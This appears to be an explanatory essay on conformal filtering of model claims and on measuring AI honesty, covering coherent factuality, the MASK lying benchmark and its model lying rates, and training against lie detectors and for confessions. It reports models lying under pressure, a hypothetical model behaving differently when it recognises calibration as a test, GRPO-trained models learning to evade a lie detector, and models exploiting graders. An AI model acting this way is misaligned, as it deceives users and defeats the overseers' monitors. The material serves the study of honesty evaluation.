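A model that answers "Yes" whenever someone asks whether its claim is true gives every claim the same score. The guarantee still holds, but the score doesn't help the filter tell true claims from false ones. In the earlier example of five claims per response, with a 10% target, the filter has to delete every claim or, if the team breaks ties at random, does no better than it would with a random score.

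Suppose the model gives informative answers during calibration but answers "Yes" for every claim in use, perhaps because it recognises the calibration questions as a test. Every claim then passes the threshold, and only 33% of responses are free of error, the same as with no filter. The guarantee therefore requires self-reports that behave the same way in calibration and in use, whether or not they are sincere.

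### True claims that mislead

The filter's labels also use a narrow standard of accuracy. Suppose a response makes two true claims about a drug, that it prevents strokes and that it doubles the risk of serious bleeding. If the second claim scores below the threshold, the filter removes it and the reader sees only the benefit. The filtered response still counts as a success because everything left in it is true, even though it may mislead the reader without anyone intending it to.

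Deleting claims can also leave an argument without its premises. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a problem about points on a straight line. GPT-4 wrote two expressions for the slope, set them equal and solved for an unknown coordinate. It later made an arithmetic error with a second coordinate. The ordinary filter removed the error, but it also removed the second expression for the slope and kept the step that began "Setting these equal". Every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer see which two expressions were set equal.

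Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard called coherent factuality. A sequence of claims meets it if each claim is deducible from the question, the earlier claims and an agreed body of knowledge. They don't define "deducible" formally, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need explaining to a pupil.

Their filter uses a graph showing which claims depend on which, generated by GPT-4o for each response in the main experiment. For each possible threshold, the method deletes the claims that score too low and then any claim that has lost one of its premises. The resulting candidate texts range from the complete response to an empty one. Annotators label the candidates for each calibration response, and the method records the least strict threshold at which that response's candidate and all stricter ones are coherently factual. The usual rank argument then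 gives a threshold at which a new response is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α. A bad graph can't invalidate this lower bound if people label the candidates directly, but it can make the filter delete too much.

In tests on the MATH responses from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment, again scored by agreement between samples, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of claims. At 85% coherent factuality, it kept nearly 90% of claims. The ordinary filter missed its targets when Rubin-Toles and colleagues judged it by the stricter standard. They also tried running the ordinary filter and then deleting unsupported claims. This produced coherent text, but it often exceeded the requested level and so removed more claims than necessary.

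Coherent text was also a better starting point for another attempt. GPT's original error rate on the problems was 28%. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it the filtered solutions to complete, with α = 5%, the error rate fell to 10% for coherent solutions and only to 26% for those from the ordinary filter.

Coherent factuality still doesn't require an answer to the question. A consistent list of true statements about triangles would pass as a solution to a probability problem. Rubin-Toles and colleagues consider this harmless in their setting because the models always attempted a relevant response. But at α = 10%, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. The method also depends on the text having a logical structure. When the researchers tried to draw graphs for biographies, they got nonsensical graphs with cycles.

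### How MASK measures lying

If truth labels can't show whether a model is honest, a team might try to label honesty itself. This requires some way to find out what a model believes. MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when the pressure is gone. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each example concerns a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test runs as follows:

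1. The model responds to a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. It might have to produce a press statement, for example.
2. The model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes/no matter, it also answers two related questions.
3. A judge model works out which version of the proposition each answer supports.
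4. A program compares the answers. If the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent belief, it counts as a lie.

Ren and colleagues record evasive responses and inconsistent beliefs separately and don't count them as lies. They measure accuracy by comparing each of a model's beliefs, rather than its statements, with the truth.

They tested 30 models. These are some of the rates of lying:

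| Model | Examples on which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

None of the models shown in *The MASK Benchmark* stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but were no more likely to state them under pressure. A footnote to the paper's forum announcement is more cautious about the negative correlation and expresses confidence only that honesty doesn't improve with scale. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a 2025 experiment that used the MASK method.

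The rates of lying don't estimate how often these models lie in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page, contributors wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against seven models, including versions of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Nobody tuned the prompts specifically to mislead later models.

### Newer results and the choice of what counts as a lie

Scores on the leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, now range from about 42 to 96. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 in its reasoning mode. The score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so evasion and having no clear belief both count as honest. Scale Labs puts these two outcomes at roughly 25–35% of responses. If they make up 30% of a model's responses, a score of 95 means that the model stated its belief in 65% of examples and lied in 5%, which is about 7% of the examples where it had a belief and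 took a position.

An empty response has the same role in claim filtering, and in both cases a system can improve its score by saying less. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), one form of training against deception gave the reasoning model QwQ low rates of lying on MASK, but 32% of its reasoning traces under pressure never finished, and about 10% of its replies answered a question the model had invented. The paper doesn't count this as honesty. Another form of training halved the rate of lying under a persona without these failures.

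Results also depend on how the grader treats role-play. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6 on MASK-Rectified, a version of MASK that doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* cites a rate of 71.9% for an earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, which is above the company's 50% limit for release. Both the models and the grading differ, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from the role-play rule.

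There are reasonable arguments for either rule. A press officer's false statement can deceive the public even if the model that wrote it was following a persona. Ren and colleagues designed their prompts so that the output could plausibly mislead someone, and they assume intent to mislead from that design without testing for it separately. But a model that writes a falsehood because the user asked for one hasn't deceived that user. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* treats requests for disinformation as a test of harmlessness instead of honesty towards the user. Such requests make up 12.4% of the private MASK examples.

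### What a guarantee with honesty labels would cover

A team could use such labels in the ordinary calibration procedure. A claim would count as bad if it contradicted a belief elicited by neutral questions, and the rest of the method would stay the same. The procedure would then guarantee that at least 90% of filtered responses contain no claim that contradicts an elicited belief. It would not limit factual errors, because a response could contain 100 false claims and still meet this standard if none of them contradicted an elicited belief.

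Self-assessment would probably work much better as a score for honesty labels than for truth labels. Asking a model neutrally whether its claim is true is almost the same as measuring its belief about that claim, so the score and the honesty label should usually agree. The filter could then meet its target while deleting little besides the claims that contradict the model's beliefs. No study described here has tested this.

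The same closeness is a weakness. If a model kept up a falsehood without pressure, its statement, elicited belief and self-assessment would all agree, and the claim would count as honest. MASK detects only lies that a model drops once the pressure is removed. It also misses lies of omission. In a comment under the announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, the MASK team acknowledges that these count as evasion, although they still affect what a user believes. A filter calibrated on MASK labels would inherit both gaps.

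The labels contain ordinary errors too. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. The 13.6% disagreement rate is higher than the 10% failure rate a user might want. Labelling also takes a lot of computation. MASK needs up to five extra answers for each yes/no proposition, so a response with twenty such claims could need 100 extra answers before judging could begin.

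A team that cared about both accuracy and honesty could label a claim as bad if it was false or contradicted the elicited belief. A single calibration at α = 10% would then cover both kinds of failure. This guarantee would be at least as strict as the one with truth labels alone, so meeting it would leave the same amount of text or less.

### Whether models have beliefs to measure

This kind of guarantee is a guarantee of honesty only if the elicited answers are beliefs. Ren and colleagues accept that this is controversial and define belief by behaviour. A model believes what it says when it is under no pressure, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked for the capital, and should give directions to Paris when asked how to get to the capital.

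They cite earlier experiments that found internal representations that could play this role. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the board internally, and Llama 2 models have structured representations of places and dates. In their own tests, larger models passed the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if the models' answers came from a stable picture of the world.

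They also asked GPT-4o about its responses afterwards, with a follow-up prompt designed to remove the pressure. Excluding evasive cases, its admissions and denials of lying matched the MASK labels 83.6% of the time. This is moderately better than always giving the same answer. A model that admitted to lying every time would have matched about 59–68% of the labels, if between 25% and 35% of GPT-4o's responses were evasive or lacked a belief. An admission shows that GPT-4o can recognise the falsehood on rereading it, but not that the model represented the statement as false while writing it.

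Sceptics can reply that a model can answer consistently without holding a belief. It could have learned to produce the same sentence in response to many similar questions, and a consistently repeated error would pass MASK's checks as easily as a true belief. Evidence from hidden states doesn't resolve this either, since Levinstein and Herrmann's correctness probes failed on simple negations and those of Azizian and colleagues mostly failed on new tasks. If a model had one general representation of what it takes to be true, these probes should have transferred better, unless the probing method was unsuited to finding it.

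An answer that is stable in the neutral setting may not be stable elsewhere. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers after seeing several other agents give a wrong answer, or after reading misleading material from sources with more or less authority. If the model then changes its answer, the change may reflect either conformity or a new belief. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim new evidence for this reason. Users' prompts can include such claims, so in deployment a contradiction between two answers would often be ambiguous.

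The conformal calculation limits how often a model's claims contradict its answers to neutral questions, and it is the same whether or not those answers express beliefs. Readers who accept the answers as beliefs can treat this as a limit on one form of dishonesty, while sceptics can treat it as a limit on inconsistency between two kinds of prompt, which is still useful to know.

### Training against a lie detector

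A developer might also use a model's internal signals in training to make it more honest. If a probe can recognise lies from hidden states, penalising the lies it catches might teach the model to tell the truth, or to lie in ways the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that either can happen.

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples called DolusChat. In each one, a system prompt supplies some facts, a user asks about them, and there are two responses, one truthful and one deceptive. For example, an app's internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. They call a response deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the prompt, so they don't need to elicit a belief from the model.

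Using 5% of the examples, they trained a detector on the hidden states of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then simulated reviewers who like deceptive answers unless the detector exposes them. A lie that escaped the detector was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a lie that the detector caught −1. They trained models on the resulting preferences in two ways. With DPO (direct preference optimisation), a model learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses during training and learns from how they score, so it can discover what works by trial and error. These are three of the resulting models, tested on 100 prompts:

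| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Responses that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The point values help explain the jump. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that can't tell which lies will escape earns an average of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points per lie. This is more than the 1 point for the truth only if t is below one third. Models trained with GRPO became deceptive at detection rates more than twice that, so they must have learned which lies would escape. Cundy and Gleave's finding that the trained models evaded the detector used in training almost every time supports this.

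The outcome also depended on regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed. At the weakest setting, these responses all followed one template, which started with a note about "responding with caution" and continued with vague "initial reports".

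For conformal methods, the order of training and calibration matters. Suppose a team sets a threshold on the detector's score and then trains the model against the same detector. A threshold that stopped 57% of lies before training might stop almost none afterwards, and the model might also lie far more often. The original guarantee would no longer hold. Calibrating again on the trained model's responses would restore it, because the rank argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained. But the filter would probably have to delete much more, since training would have favoured lies that the detector scores like truths.

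The score might still be somewhat useful. Many lies from the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time still got higher detector scores than truthful responses did, although they fell short of the original cut-off. A lower cut-off could catch them but would raise more false alarms. However, the detector always used the original model's hidden states, so the trained model could evade it only through its choice of words. A self-assessment score would normally come from the trained model's own hidden states, which training also changes. The experiment does not show whether evasion would then be easier.

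Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch over 90% of lies, avoiding training methods that encourage exploration, regularising strongly towards an honest model, and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for evasion. By the same reasoning, a team that trains on one self-assessment score would do better to filter with a different one.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's work in late 2025 on training models to confess targets the self-report itself. A model confesses when it admits, after answering, that something was wrong with its answer. Its probability of confessing, with the sign reversed, could serve as a conformity score, much like the yes/no probability.

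The value of that score would depend on why the model's claims are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with 100 errors, suppose that 60 of the errors are lies and 40 are sincere mistakes. If training made the model confess to every lie and to nothing else, the AUROC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The filter could remove all the lies without removing any true claims. But the 40 mistakes would have the same score as the true claims, because the model can confess only to what it recognises as wrong. If errors are independent and each response has five claims, 0.96⁵, or 82%, of responses would be free of error after the filter removed the lies. To reach 90%, the filter would have to delete about half of the remaining claims at random.

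The way confessions are rewarded in training also affects how informative the score is. If confessing reduced the reward for the original answer, a model could gain by not confessing errors that the grader would otherwise miss, much as the GRPO models gained from undetected lies. If every confession earned a reward, accurate or not, the model might confess to everything, which would make the score uninformative. Rewarding only accurate confessions requires a grader that can identify them, and a model could still learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. If the same grader then labelled the calibration set, the confessions would look more reliable than they were and the threshold could be too lenient. A team can reduce this risk by calibrating after training, with labels from people or from a grader not used in training.
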